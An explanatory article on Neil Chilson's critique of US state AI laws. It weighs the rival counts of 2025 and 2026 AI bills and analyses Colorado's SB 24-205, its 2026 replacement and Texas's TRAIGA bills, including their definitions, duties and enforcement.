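# Neil Chilson's critique of state AI laws: Colorado, Texas and the patchwork argument

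## Chilson's argument and the number of state AI bills

Neil Chilson is an American lawyer and computer scientist who argues that US states are passing too many artificial intelligence (AI) laws and drafting them badly. He was chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, which handles consumer protection and competition. He now heads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a non-profit that promotes emerging technologies, and writes a newsletter, *Getting Out of Control*. Congress has passed no general AI law, so most of the new rules that American AI companies face come from state legislatures.

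Chilson has made versions of his case since at least November 2022, when he and the policy analyst Adam Thierer warned of a "coming onslaught" of state and local rules on algorithmic fairness. A compact version went to the White House on 14 March 2025, when the administration was collecting ideas for a national AI plan. Chilson and Smith (2025), in *Comment on Request for Information*, wrote as joint authors; Josh T. Smith leads the Abundance Institute's energy work. The argument has four steps:

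1. State legislatures have a very large number of AI bills before them.
2. The duties in those bills are vague and differ from state to state. The comment's example is Colorado's 2024 law, SB 24-205, a regulation "that no one knows how to implement".
3. The costs reach beyond the states that pass the laws, because an AI company usually sells one product across the whole country. The comment describes this as a threat to American dominance in AI, with China ready to take the lead.
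4. The country therefore needs one national policy with a "light touch". An executive order would announce it, Congress would override restrictive state laws, and the Attorney General would back lawsuits against states that burden interstate commerce.

In this debate, a *patchwork* is a set of many state laws with different or conflicting rules for the same AI product. *Preemption* means that federal law overrides state law. R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* explains that preemption is "express" when the federal statute itself forbids states to make or enforce certain laws. The paper discusses a 2025 proposal, which Congress did not adopt, to stop states from enforcing AI-specific laws for ten years.

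State bills often divide responsibility between the *developer*, the organisation that builds an AI system, and the *deployer*, the business that uses it. A firm that sells résumé-screening software is a developer, and an employer that screens applicants with it is a deployer. If the software unlawfully rejects older applicants more often than younger ones, that is *algorithmic discrimination*. Colorado's 2024 law defined the term as "unlawful differential treatment or impact" resulting from the use of an AI system, as quoted in MultiState's *Colorado Proposes Narrowing of Landmark AI Law* (2025).

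### Where "1,000 bills" comes from

Chilson and Smith wrote that state legislatures were considering more than 700 AI bills at the end of February 2025, and that the total would "probably top 1000" by the end of their sessions. They took the count from MultiState, a firm that tracks legislation. Their prediction soon proved correct. MultiState listed 995 bills around the start of May. On 9 May, Frazier and Thierer (2025), in *1,000 AI Bills*, put the pace at almost eight new bills a day and urged Congress to preempt the states. Chilson wrote that month of an "avalanche" of more than 1,000 bills. The final figure for the year was 1,208, according to MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy*, compared with 634 in 2024.

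MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation* did count 700 bills, but according to its method note, the firm defines "AI-related" broadly and pools the interests of all its clients. The list includes bills to set up study committees, budget items for AI education, and bills on driverless cars and facial recognition. It also includes "right to compute" bills and regulatory sandboxes, which let companies test products under relaxed rules. Chilson and Smith recommend both of those in the same comment that opens with the 700 bills, so the total includes some legislation of a kind that Chilson wants.

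The National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL) also counts AI bills broadly, while the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit that works on data and privacy policy, looks for bills likely to affect what private companies do. Its report *The State of State AI* (2025) excludes bills that only mention AI in passing, changes to criminal statutes, and bills on elections, housing, agriculture and public education, among others. It includes bills on government use of AI if they would bind private vendors.

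Two more lists appear in *Debunking The Deregulators* (Winters and Weiland, 2025), a rebuttal from the Consumer Federation of America. One is a Vanderbilt University database that includes nearly everything. The other, from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), includes only bills that govern private organisations and apply across industries. Brookings' *How different states are approaching AI* uses another count, by its own researchers.

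| Tracker and date of count | Bills in 2025 | Became law |
|---|---|---|
| MultiState, full year | 1,208 | 144 |
| Vanderbilt, 11 August (Winters and Weiland) | 1,065 | 219 |
| NCSL, autumn (Gluck, Do and Rice) | 1,033 | not given |
| Brookings, 27 June | 260 | 22 |
| Future of Privacy Forum, September | 210 | 20, of which 9 awaited signature |
| IAPP, July (Winters and Weiland) | 56 | 6 |

The largest total is more than twenty times the smallest, for the same year and the same fifty states. Counts of laws also differ, though they should be easier to agree on. *More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later* (Jamison and Palacios Figueroa, 2026) puts the number at roughly 100 for 2025, less than half the Vanderbilt figure.

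Minor counting rules also affect the figures. In New York, a single law often starts as two companion bills, one in each chamber. MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) counts both as bills introduced but merges them once they become law, which makes the number of proposals look larger and the share enacted look smaller.

### How far the number shrinks

MultiState's figures are the clearest example because they all come from one list. Legislators introduced 1,208 bills in 2025 and enacted 144 of them. MultiState classified 67 of these laws, the largest group, as dealing with deepfakes, mostly by punishing people who make or spread them. Another 27 contained no mandates, and 22 applied only to public bodies. The remaining 28 laws placed specific mandates on private developers or deployers, about one for every 43 bills introduced.

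Most of the 28 are narrow. When MultiState classified the first 26 in November 2025, it put only five in its "broad" categories. The others covered matters such as chatbots that pose as nurses and health insurers that let software refuse a treatment. Food delivery companies in California must now let customers reach a person. Such rules cost something to follow, but they are much narrower than the comprehensive Colorado law that Chilson cites as a warning.

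MultiState applies its test for private mandates only to bills that became law, so its figures do not show how many of the failed bills would have regulated companies. Gluck, Do and Rice (2025) provide a rough answer in the supplement to the Future of Privacy Forum's report, where they sorted the bills on the NCSL's list by whether they set obligations for industry. They found 295 that did and 685 that did not, a total of 980, although they give the list's total as 1,033. On those numbers, about 30% of the bills would have put duties on companies. Comparing MultiState's 28 laws with these 295 bills would not give a meaningful success rate, because the two groups come from different lists with different definitions. IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026) gives a different count based on the NCSL's own label, reporting that the NCSL tracked 589 "private sector"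 AI bills in 2025.

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, asked online, in *Has anyone done a breakdown of the various state-level AI bills*, whether the figure of more than 1,000 bills was "grouping a ton of different things together". He then went through the bills on the list behind that figure and reviewed other people's analyses. He concluded that roughly 40% of the bills were not really about AI, and that roughly 90% of the rest seemed to place no specific requirements on AI developers. About 80% of state bills on any subject fail to pass.

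Adler's rates imply that of 1,000 bills, 600 concern AI, 60 of those bind developers, and about a dozen of those 60 become law. The last figure assumes that developer bills pass as often as other bills, which nobody has shown. Adler himself said he would be surprised if more than about 40 proposed bills a year mattered for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models.

Adler's filter is narrower than Chilson's complaint. A bill can leave developers alone and still put heavy duties on the employers, landlords and banks that deploy AI, and Colorado's law placed duties on both groups. In the NCSL breakdown, about 30% of all the bills on the list place some kind of obligation on industry, five times the 6% that Adler's rates imply. Adler also asked critics who think these laws contradict each other to point to the contradictions instead of implying them with a count. In their comment,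 Chilson and Smith write that many states are considering legislation "similar" to Colorado's, and in the next sentence describe the result as a patchwork of "conflicting" rules. Similar laws can conflict in their definitions or deadlines, but Chilson and Smith name no two provisions that do.

The Consumer Federation of America's rebuttal is more combative and less careful. Winters and Weiland stress that only 21% of the bills in the Vanderbilt database became law, and that the other 846 stalled, failed or were vetoed. But they counted in August, and the year's two most prominent AI safety bills, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, were still waiting for a governor's decision in September. Both became law. They also point out that AI bills made up only about 0.4% of the nearly 250,000 bills that states introduce in a year. That percentage is a poor measure of the burden on a company,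 which has to follow the laws that apply to it however many other bills legislatures consider.

Their evidence on party is stronger. Of the 219 laws, 136 came from states that Donald Trump won in 2024, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that California and New York are imposing their politics on everyone else. But Thierer made that claim, while Chilson and Smith had said outright that Republican-led states were part of the problem.

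Some who share Chilson's worries no longer rely on the number of bills. Dean Ball, a critic of state AI laws and former Trump White House adviser, says in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The AI Patchwork Emerges* (2026) that the vast majority of the 2025 bills were harmless. The R Street Institute's *AI Policy Contagion* treats the number of bills as less worrying than how fast bad ideas spread from state to state.

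### What the shrinking leaves standing

Chilson has a good reply to these counts, which is that a failed bill is often only delayed. Of the 44 states that entered the second year of a two-year session in 2026, 23 let unfinished bills carry over, according to MultiState. In the other states, sponsors can file again. California's governor vetoed Senator Scott Wiener's first AI safety bill in 2024 and signed a successor in 2025. Connecticut passed a narrowed AI bill in 2026 after two failures, according to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026). Companies can't safely ignore a bill until it passes, so even bills that fail take up lawyers' time.

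The second part of the reply is that one state's law can be enough to affect the whole country. A developer that offers the same model everywhere may find it easier to follow California's rules nationwide than to build a separate version for California. OpenAI spoke approvingly of a similar effect when it endorsed an Illinois bill on frontier models in 2026. It described a kind of reverse federalism in which, as Engine paraphrases it, a few large states set a standard that the rest of the market follows. If so, 28 laws could have more effect than 1,000 bills, and which state passes a law matters more than the total.

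This preserves the claim that costs cross state lines but somewhat weakens the claim that state laws conflict. The Illinois bill follows the California and New York laws on transparency and adds outside audits. States that copy one another produce something closer to a common rulebook than to fifty separate ones. In *Patchwork or Consensus?*, a memo for the conservative Institute for Family Studies, Hayden (2026) examined 276 state AI laws from 2023 to 2025 and found only 33 with rules specific to developers or deployers, in 12 states. Hayden reads them as an emerging consensus. Engine, which advocates for startups, considers much the same set of laws and concludes that a company with users in a dozen states faces a dozen sets of obligations. Deciding between these readings requires comparing the laws' provisions as well as counting bills.

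### The count in 2026

The number of bills has kept growing. By 20 March 2026 the NCSL had listed more than 800 for the year, according to Free State Foundation's *State Lawmakers Are Not Waiting for Washington to Regulate AI* (2026). By June the total had passed 1,500, according to both Engine and Goodwin's *Congress and State Lawmakers Are Racing to Keep Up With AI* (2026). If that count is comparable with MultiState's for 2025, the number rose by about a quarter, even though Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota held no regular session in 2026. On 1 December the technology industry's trade association still complained of fragmentation and expected more bills in 2027. Jones (2026) wrote in *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* that nearly every state in session had introduced AI legislation.

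The number of new AI laws has not grown in step with the number of bills. Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, counted 109 new AI laws by 1 July, against 121 at the same point in 2025 and 159 by the end of that year. They came from 29 states, down from 39. Brennen thinks federal pressure may have discouraged some legislatures, though a good part of the drop could be because four legislatures did not meet. The total has risen since July because California, which had not enacted any of its 2026 bills by then, has passed several on chatbots and digital replicas.

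The number of bills therefore grew as Chilson had forecast, but the number of laws was slightly behind the previous year's pace at the last full count. The contents of the bills also moved away from what he had warned about. Levy (2026), in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, reported for the Associated Press that state lawmakers gave up many of their wide-ranging bills and returned with more targeted ones. Companion chatbots became the most active subject, with 14 new laws by July across Republican-run and Democratic-run states. Broad laws against algorithmic discrimination declined in what Brennen describes as a "near total collapse", and Colorado replaced its own before it took effect.

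## Colorado's SB 24-205

Governor Jared Polis signed SB 24-205, also known as the Colorado AI Act, on 17 May 2024. Legislators postponed its start and then replaced it, so no company ever had to comply. Chilson uses the law as his main example of bad state regulation. He argues that businesses can't tell whether it applies to them and that nobody knows how to put it into practice. The Act's text is detailed enough to check the first claim, and two years of attempts to amend it provide evidence on the second.

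### How the 2024 Act worked

Most of the duties applied only to "high-risk" AI systems. Three definitions in the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) determined which systems those were:

- An *AI system* is any machine-based system that "infers" from its inputs how to generate outputs, such as predictions or recommendations, that can influence physical or virtual environments.
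- A *consequential decision* has a significant effect on whether a Colorado resident gets, or on what terms, a job, education, a loan or other financial service, housing, insurance, health care, legal help or an essential government service.
- A *substantial factor* is something that assists in making a consequential decision, is capable of altering its outcome, and comes from an AI system.

An AI system was high-risk if it made a consequential decision or was a substantial factor in making one. The same language model could therefore be high-risk when an employer used it to judge applicants but not to draft a newsletter.

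Developers and deployers of high-risk systems had to use "reasonable care" to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. Reasonable care is a flexible standard, so a company can't be certain in advance that it has met it. The Act reduced that uncertainty by requiring courts to presume that a company had used reasonable care if it had carried out its other duties under the Act, unless the attorney general produced evidence to the contrary.

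For a developer, those other duties were mostly paperwork. It had to give deployers a description of the system's foreseeable uses and known misuses, summaries of the training data, and the known limitations and discrimination risks. It also had to explain how it had tested the system and how to monitor it, and to publish a summary of its high-risk systems. If it learned that one of those systems had probably caused algorithmic discrimination, it had 90 days to tell the attorney general and the deployers it knew of. It could withhold trade secrets.

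Deployers had more to do:

- run a risk management programme that was reasonable in light of a recognised framework, such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency
- complete an impact assessment every year, and within 90 days of any substantial modification, covering the system's purpose, data, performance and discrimination risks
- tell people, before the decision, that a high-risk system would help to make it
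- give anyone who received an unfavourable decision the main reasons, the part the AI played, a chance to correct wrong data, and an appeal to a human where technically feasible
- report any algorithmic discrimination they discovered to the attorney general within 90 days

Deployers with fewer than 50 full-time employees did not need a risk programme, an impact assessment or a public website statement. They still had to use reasonable care, give the notices and offer the appeal. To qualify, they could not train the system on their own data and had to use it as the developer intended. The system also had to be one that "continues learning" from other people's data. Read literally, that condition denies the exemption to a small business whose software has stopped learning, a result the legislature is very unlikely to have intended.

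Only the attorney general could enforce the Act, and it gave individuals no right to sue. A company had a defence if it found and fixed a violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or internal review, and otherwise followed a recognised risk framework. Legal Dive, a trade publication for company lawyers, described this as more lenient treatment for businesses that make an effort.

### Calculators and spellcheckers

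Chilson made his best-known criticism of the Act in May 2025, in a contribution to *Expert Perspectives on 10-Year Moratorium on Enforcement of US State AI Laws* (Hendrix, 2025). He wrote that the law "casts such a wide net" that its drafters felt the need to say that tools like spellcheckers and calculators "don't count as AI". He criticized the law as unclear because this exclusion no longer applies when such a tool is "a substantial factor" in a consequential decision.

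Chilson has the exclusion slightly wrong. The Act excluded 18 listed technologies, including calculators, spellcheckers, databases, spreadsheets and spam filters, from the "high-risk" category, but its definition of an AI system had no exceptions. The duty to tell consumers that they are interacting with AI, unless it is obvious, applied to any AI system intended to interact with them, high-risk or not, so it could still apply to a technology on the list.

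The correction weakens the implication that Colorado was about to regulate calculators. A calculator that carries out fixed arithmetic does not "infer" anything in the ordinary sense, so it is not an AI system. Only an AI system can be high-risk or produce a substantial factor, so using a calculator to work out a loan applicant's debts would not have triggered the Act. A modern spellchecker built on a language model probably does infer. If a company rejected every job applicant whose cover letter the spellchecker marked down, the software would be high-risk. That seems sensible, since the company would be using it to decide who gets a job.

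But Chilson had found a real drafting fault, and it is worse than he described. A calculator that plays no substantial part in a consequential decision was never high-risk under the main definition, so it needed no exclusion. If it does play such a part, the "unless" clause cancels the exclusion and the main definition applies. The list therefore never changes whether a calculator, or any of the other 17 technologies, is high-risk, and a business owner who found "spreadsheets" on it could not learn from it whether a particular spreadsheet was covered.

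The more serious uncertainty is in the phrase "substantial factor". Under the Act, an output qualified if it helped with the decision and was capable of changing the result, even if it had changed nothing. This is broader than the everyday meaning, which suggests something important. The term also included any AI-generated content about a person that someone used as "a basis" for the decision, but legislators did not say how minor a basis could be.

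### A spreadsheet and a résumé scorer

Suppose an employer in Denver with 200 staff has 500 applicants for one job. A recruiter types each applicant's years of experience into a spreadsheet, sorts the column and interviews the top 20. Hiring is a consequential decision and the sorted list affects it, but the recruiter chose the rule and the software only applied it. The better reading is that no AI system is involved and the employer has no duties under the Act. Another reading is possible because legislators did not define "infers" and, by listing spreadsheets with an "unless" clause, implied that some could be high-risk. Chilson said only that the usual definition of AI was "arguably" broad enough to cover advanced spreadsheets.

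The answer changes if an analyst adds a formula, fitted to data on past hires, that predicts how long each applicant will stay. Deriving weights from data looks much more like inference, and the recruiter uses the predictions to choose, so the employer should assume that the Act applies. The employer might argue that ranking applicants is only a "narrow procedural task", which the Act excluded from the high-risk category unconditionally, but legislators didn't define that term either.

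Now suppose the employer buys a model that reads résumés and scores them from 0 to 100, and the recruiter opens only the 20 with the highest scores. There is little doubt that the law applies, because the software is an AI system and its scores concern individual people and determine who gets considered. The vendor owes reasonable care and the documentation. The employer owes reasonable care, the risk programme, the annual impact assessment and notice to all 500 applicants. It must also give each rejected applicant an explanation, a chance to correct errors and an appeal. With 30 staff instead of 200, the employer could probably drop the programme and the assessment, but not the notices or appeals.

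Whether the law applies is again unclear if the recruiter reads all 500 résumés and glances at the scores afterwards. The scores could still change a close decision, so they are "capable of altering" the outcome, and the cautious choice is to comply. Chilson's charge that the law is vague is strongest in cases like this one, where a person makes the decision with software as an aid.

### "No one knows how to implement"

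The second charge comes from Chilson and Smith's March 2025 comment to the White House. In a footnote, they support the charge with the letter Polis sent to legislators when he signed the Act and a report by the task force the legislature set up to review the Act.

Polis signed the law "with reservations" and urged legislators to "significantly improve" it before it took effect, according to Pluribus News' *Colo. Gov signs AI regulation bill*. He complained of a "complex compliance regime" with only narrow exceptions for small deployers. DLA Piper's *Colorado enacts first-in-the-nation comprehensive AI guardrails* also quotes his objection that the Act regulated the results of using AI "regardless of intent", whereas discrimination laws usually prohibit discriminatory conduct. R Street Institute's *Colorado Opens Door to an AI Patchwork as Congress Procrastinates* quotes his request for a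 federal approach that would "limit and preempt varied compliance burdens". His statements support Chilson's wider case. But businesses may still be able to comply with complex rules, and Polis thought that they and legislators could use the time before the start date to "fine tune the provisions", according to Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024).

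The task force had 26 members, including legislators, business people, academics and consumer advocates. Between August 2024 and January 2025, it heard from companies such as Google, Microsoft and IBM, from civil liberties groups and from the attorney general's office. Its *Report and Recommendations* (Artificial Intelligence Impact Task Force, 2025) sorted the proposed changes by how hard it would be to agree on them.

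Some of its findings support the vagueness charge. Members broadly agreed that concerns about the term "consequential decision" were valid and that it needed a more specific definition. They also thought the lists of exemptions needed reworking. They firmly disagreed about "substantial factor", the term that determines which technologies the law covers.

Most of the other firm disagreements were about policy. Members could not agree on whether to keep the duty of care, whether to shrink or expand the small-business exemption, or whether companies should get time to fix violations before the attorney general acted. People can understand a 50-employee threshold and still disagree about whether it is the right one. The task force also wrote that compromise was achievable on "many issues", which would be unlikely if nobody understood the law. Its report supports the claim that important terms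 needed clarifying and that the two sides wanted different laws, which is narrower than the claim Chilson and Smith cite it for.

The attorney general could have filled some of the gaps. The Act let that office write rules on the content of risk programmes, impact assessments and notices, but did not require it to and provided no money for the work. The only figure that legislators later attached to enforcement is in the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), the law that replaced the Act. It gave the state's Department of Law $46,190 for 2026–27, on the assumption that the department would need an extra 0.4 of a full-time post. This sum is a poor guide to what the 2024 Act would have cost the state, because it relates to a narrower law and excludes costs to any state agencies that use AI to make decisions.

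Attempts to amend the Act failed in May 2025. At a special session that August, legislators moved its effective date from 1 February to 30 June 2026. DLA Piper's *Colorado* dates the change to 28 August. A rewrite passed after two years and three legislative sessions, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026). The delays show that the Act was in trouble, but they don't explain why.

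Defenders of the Act have a different explanation from Chilson's. Its chief sponsor in the state senate, Robert Rodriguez, presented it in 2024 as basic accountability and, Legal Dive reported, wondered what kind of business would be unwilling to answer for such systems. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union, another contributor to the collection edited by Hendrix, called the Act "imperfect but important". In the same collection, Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, who run the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, blamed "armies of Big Tech lobbyists" for fighting and weakening state AI rules. On that view, industry refused a workable compromise in Colorado.

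Kak and Myers West wrote about state laws in general and did not say who rejected which amendment in Colorado. Byte Back's *Colorado AI Impact Task Force Holds Final Hearing and Issues Report* describes members dividing into an industry camp and a public-interest camp that agreed on little. Industry pressure was therefore real, but the resistance came from both sides. The task force recorded proposals to make the duties stricter as well as looser, and to minimise the small-business exemption as well as expand it. The two explanations are also compatible, because lobbyists have a good argument against a loosely drafted definition, and companies that fear a broad law have a reason to keep making that argument.

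Rodriguez later conceded part of the criticism. "It was pretty aggressive," he told CBS News (2026) when Polis signed the replacement, adding that he may have been a little ahead of his time. He admitted that the law was too ambitious but did not say it was impossible to carry out.

### What replaced the Act

The legislature passed SB 26-189 on 9 May 2026 and Polis signed it five days later. The bill formally repealed the whole of the relevant part of Colorado's statutes and enacted a new version in its place, though some accounts describe it as an amendment. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), from the privacy advocacy group EPIC, says that the bill repeals "significant portions" of the Act. The new law applies to consequential decisions made on or after 1 January 2027.

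It replaces the high-risk category with "automated decision-making technology", meaning technology that processes personal data and computes an output used to make, guide or assist a decision about an individual. The law applies when that output "materially influences" a consequential decision. It no longer lists legal services as a covered field.

| | 2024 Act | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Calculators and spellcheckers | Not high-risk "unless" a substantial factor | Excluded outright |
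| Influence needed | Output is capable of altering the decision | Output is more than a minimal factor and affects the outcome |
| Duty of care against algorithmic discrimination | Developers and deployers | None |
| Risk programme and impact assessments | Deployers, with an exemption for small ones | None |
| Documents from developer to deployer | Required | Required, in shorter form |
| Notice before the decision | Directly to the person where possible | A prominent public notice is enough |
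| Explanation of an unfavourable decision | Required | Required within 30 days |
| Correction of data and human review | Required, with review where technically feasible | Required on request, with review where commercially reasonable |
| Time to fix a violation | No set period | 60 days in most cases, until 2030 |

The small-business exemption is also gone, but this matters little to small deployers because it covered only duties that no longer exist. Like everyone else, they must keep records for three years. The new law confirms that companies remain liable under Colorado's existing discrimination laws. It divides fault between developer and deployer according to each one's responsibility, and voids contract terms that shift liability for a company's own discrimination to the other party.

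The law now clearly excludes the Denver employer's simple spreadsheet, because the spreadsheet requires human analysis and uses no machine learning. The law still covers the résumé scorer, since scoring and ranking are among the listed ways of influencing a decision. The employer must post a notice, explain rejections, correct errors, offer human review and keep records, but needs no impact assessment. It is still unclear whether the law covers the spreadsheet with a fitted formula, because legislators did not say whether a basic statistical formula counts as machine learning.

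This fully answers Chilson's spellchecker objection. The open-ended duty of care and most of the paperwork are also gone. His complaint about implementation is partly answered, because the attorney general *must* now adopt rules on explanations, corrections and human review by 1 January 2027, and may issue examples of what "materially influence" means.

Those rules have revived the argument. The Department of Law published an interim draft on 6 October 2026 and held a hearing on 26 October. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, objected in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that the draft stretched "materially influence" beyond the statute. Crenshaw also complained that final rules would arrive only shortly before the start date, and asked for at least twelve months after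 their publication. The department had offered a weaker assurance, that it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". EPIC pressed for stronger rules at the hearing and filed joint comments with two other consumer groups. Businesses were still disputing how to apply the central term of Colorado's now much narrower law two months before it was due to start.

Colorado's rewrite of the law does not meet Chilson's demand for a single national policy. California's rules on automated decisions also begin on 1 January 2027, and Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, calls the two states' thresholds for coverage "vastly different".

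## Texas's original bill and other algorithmic-discrimination bills

Chilson made the general case against laws like Colorado's eighteen months before Colorado passed one. In *The Coming Onslaught of "Algorithmic Fairness" Regulations*, written for the Federalist Society, a conservative legal network, Chilson and Thierer (2022) warned of one of the largest expansions of economic and social regulation in recent history. They argued that fairness rules would end "permissionless innovation", under which a company can launch software without first proving it safe, and would make algorithms "guilty until proven innocent". Because an algorithm is any set of instructions for a computer, they thought the rules could reach software in every industry.

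They also had practical objections. A machine learning system gets its behaviour from data, so certifying the algorithm alone would not show how fair the system is in use. Developers release new versions weekly or daily, and a certification step would slow them to "the speed of government". They cited a European Commission estimate that the quality management systems in the EU's planned AI Act would cost a company $193,000 to $330,000 to set up and $71,400 a year to maintain.

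Chilson and Thierer accepted audits and impact assessments but wanted them to be voluntary, with companies hiring consultants, law firms or professional bodies to carry them out. If an algorithm still harmed someone, the victim could turn to ordinary lawsuits, consumer protection law and "many layers of anti-discrimination regulations".

The objection about data works against approval before launch, which neither Colorado nor Texas went on to propose, but not against a yearly impact assessment, because the deployer assesses a trained system that is already in use. The argument from existing discrimination law is harder to answer.

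### Unequal results and existing law

Suppose 200 men and 100 women apply for a job, and software that ranks their résumés passes 60 of the men (30%) and 15 of the women (15%) to a recruiter. Without being told to prefer men, the software had learned from past hires to favor unbroken employment, and more of the women had taken time out to raise children.

This is *disparate impact*, in which a neutral-looking practice harms one group more than others. If the employer had set the software to mark women down, that would be intentional discrimination. Federal employment law covers both. Under guidelines that federal agencies adopted in 1978, a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate is a warning sign, and here the women's rate is only half of the men's. The employer can still win by showing that unbroken employment is relevant to the job and necessary for the business, unless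 the applicants can point to a fairer method that works as well.

All of this applies whether a person or a program did the sorting, so Chilson and Thierer were right that discrimination by algorithm was already illegal. Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank with funding from technology companies, made the same point about Texas, objecting that the bill would add "a third layer of regulation" to federal and state law (quoted in Meyer, 2025, *Texas legislature to consider tough AI bill*).

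The reply is that people can't contest a decision if they don't know a system made it. Each rejected woman sees only her own rejection. She doesn't know software ranked her, and she can't compare the two selection rates. A court can order the employer to hand over its records, but only after someone is suspicious enough to sue.

This reply is a strong argument for telling applicants about the software, but a weaker one for the rest of the paperwork. A notice would not reveal the two rates either, though, since only the employer or its vendor can calculate them. A law could require that calculation and little else.

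The effect of existing law also depends on enforcement. Fisher Phillips' *The Next State to Regulate AI Will Be Texas* notes that President Trump ordered federal agencies in 2025 to narrow their use of disparate-impact theories. Applicants can still sue under the statute, but they can expect less help from the government than Chilson and Thierer could assume in 2022.

### What Capriglione first proposed

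Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican state representative who had also written the state's privacy law, wrote the Texas bill. He asked for outside views in January 2024 and released a 41-page draft that autumn. According to Industry Insider's *State Legislator Reveals AI Regulation Bill Draft*, he adopted a recommendation to regulate only high-risk systems that could affect individual rights. He presented the draft as a model for Republican states and a way to make Texas a "global center of AI".

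Capriglione filed the bill on 23 December 2024 as the Texas Responsible AI Governance Act (TRAIGA). The duties in the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 1709* were much like Colorado's, including reports from developers to deployers and an impact assessment every year and after any substantial modification. Capriglione also added some of his own:

- Developers had to keep detailed records of the data behind any generative AI.
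- Distributors, a group that Colorado had left out, sell or supply other companies' systems. They owed the same reasonable care as developers and had to withdraw any high-risk system that they had reason to believe broke the rules.
- Deployers had to stop using any high-risk system that broke the rules.

As in Colorado, consumers would get a notice, an explanation and an appeal. The notice had to list the factors the system would use, and the appeal covered only decisions that harmed a person's health, safety or fundamental rights. The bill exempted small businesses under the federal Small Business Administration's definition, which in some industries includes firms with hundreds of employees.

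It also banned some uses of AI, including social scoring and subliminal manipulation. One ban covered any system "capable of producing" illegal sexual deepfakes. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology largely supported the bill but saw this ban as a threat to free speech.

Fines ran from $50,000 to $100,000 for a violation that a company failed to fix within 30 days, and up to $200,000 for a banned use. A company that continued a violation faced up to $40,000 a day. A new AI council could adopt rules, including standards for "ethical" AI development. Dean Ball, in an essay republished by the Foundation for American Innovation, called it the most powerful AI regulator in America. That reading was possible, but the council could adopt only rules "necessary to administer its duties", and most of those duties were to study problems and advise the government.

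Ball also warned that companies would constantly be rewriting their documents, because developers modify the most advanced language models almost every month. But the bill counted a modification as substantial only if it was deliberate and increased the risk of algorithmic discrimination, so many routine updates would not have qualified. Ball's objection about open-source models was stronger. Their developers kept their exemption only if they took reasonable steps to prevent high-risk uses, which seems hard to do once anyone can download the model.

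The bill covered fewer systems than Colorado's Act. It treated an AI output as a "substantial factor" only if someone considered it, it was likely to change the outcome, and it weighed more than any other factor. If a recruiter reads every résumé and glances at the software's scores afterwards, the scores are not a substantial factor under this definition, so the bill settled a case that Colorado's Act left unclear. Scherer thought the definition was too narrow, and Meyer quotes his warning that companies could escape the law by having a person "rubber-stamp" the software's recommendations.

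Other parts of the bill support Chilson's complaint about careless drafting. Capriglione's list of excluded technologies had the same circular "unless" clause as Colorado's. The bill also treated hiring as a consequential decision but defined "consumer" to exclude anyone acting in an "employment context", so it is unclear whether the bill protected job applicants at all.

### What Texas enacted

On 14 March 2025 Capriglione filed a replacement, *H.B. No. 149*. It passed the House 146 to 3 in April and the Senate 31 to 0 in May. Governor Greg Abbott signed it on 22 June, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

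| | Original TRAIGA (HB 1709) | Enacted TRAIGA (HB 149) |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | High-risk systems, with some bans for all AI | Any AI system |
| Small businesses | Exempt | Covered |
| Discrimination | Reasonable care against foreseeable risks | Ban on AI developed or deployed with intent to discriminate unlawfully |
| Disparate impact | Counts if existing law forbids it | "Not sufficient by itself" to show intent |
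| Reports, risk policies and impact assessments | Required | None |
| Telling people about AI | Companies with high-risk systems | Government agencies and health care providers |
| Explanation and appeal | Yes | None |
| Social scoring | Banned for everyone | Banned for government |
| AI council | Could adopt rules | Can't adopt binding rules |
| Time to fix a violation | 30 days | 60 days |
| Penalty for a fixable violation left unfixed | $50,000 to $100,000 | $10,000 to $12,000 |

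The enacted Texas law covers more systems and companies than the original bill would have, but requires much less of them. It prohibits private companies from using AI to discriminate intentionally, to encourage suicide, violence or crime, to produce illegal sexual material, or solely to violate constitutional rights.

The employer whose software passed women at half the rate of men would not be liable under this law without other evidence of intent. The women could still bring a disparate-impact claim under federal law, because the Texas law left that claim unchanged.

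The argument that discrimination is already illegal applies better to the enacted law, HB 149, than to HB 1709, the bill it replaced. HB 1709 also covered only discrimination that existing law forbade, but it added ways to prevent and detect it. HB 149 mostly repeats the prohibition, and Fisher Phillips, a law firm for employers, calls it a clarification of what was "effectively already the case". Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill* partly defends the law by arguing that, because the test is intent, a company could break it without discriminating against anyone. That adds little in practice, since the attorney general can't seek a penalty over a system nobody has deployed.

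The attorney general gained the power to investigate complaints made through an official website, and can demand information about a system's purpose, training data, performance and known limitations. Tech Policy Press' *Texas Just Created a New Model for State AI Regulation* predicts that the state will review many companies and punish few. A cautious company may keep much of the documentation that HB 1709 would have required, in case the state asks for it. Legislators gave the attorney general until 1 September 2026 to set up the complaints page, so there has been little time to see how the power works.

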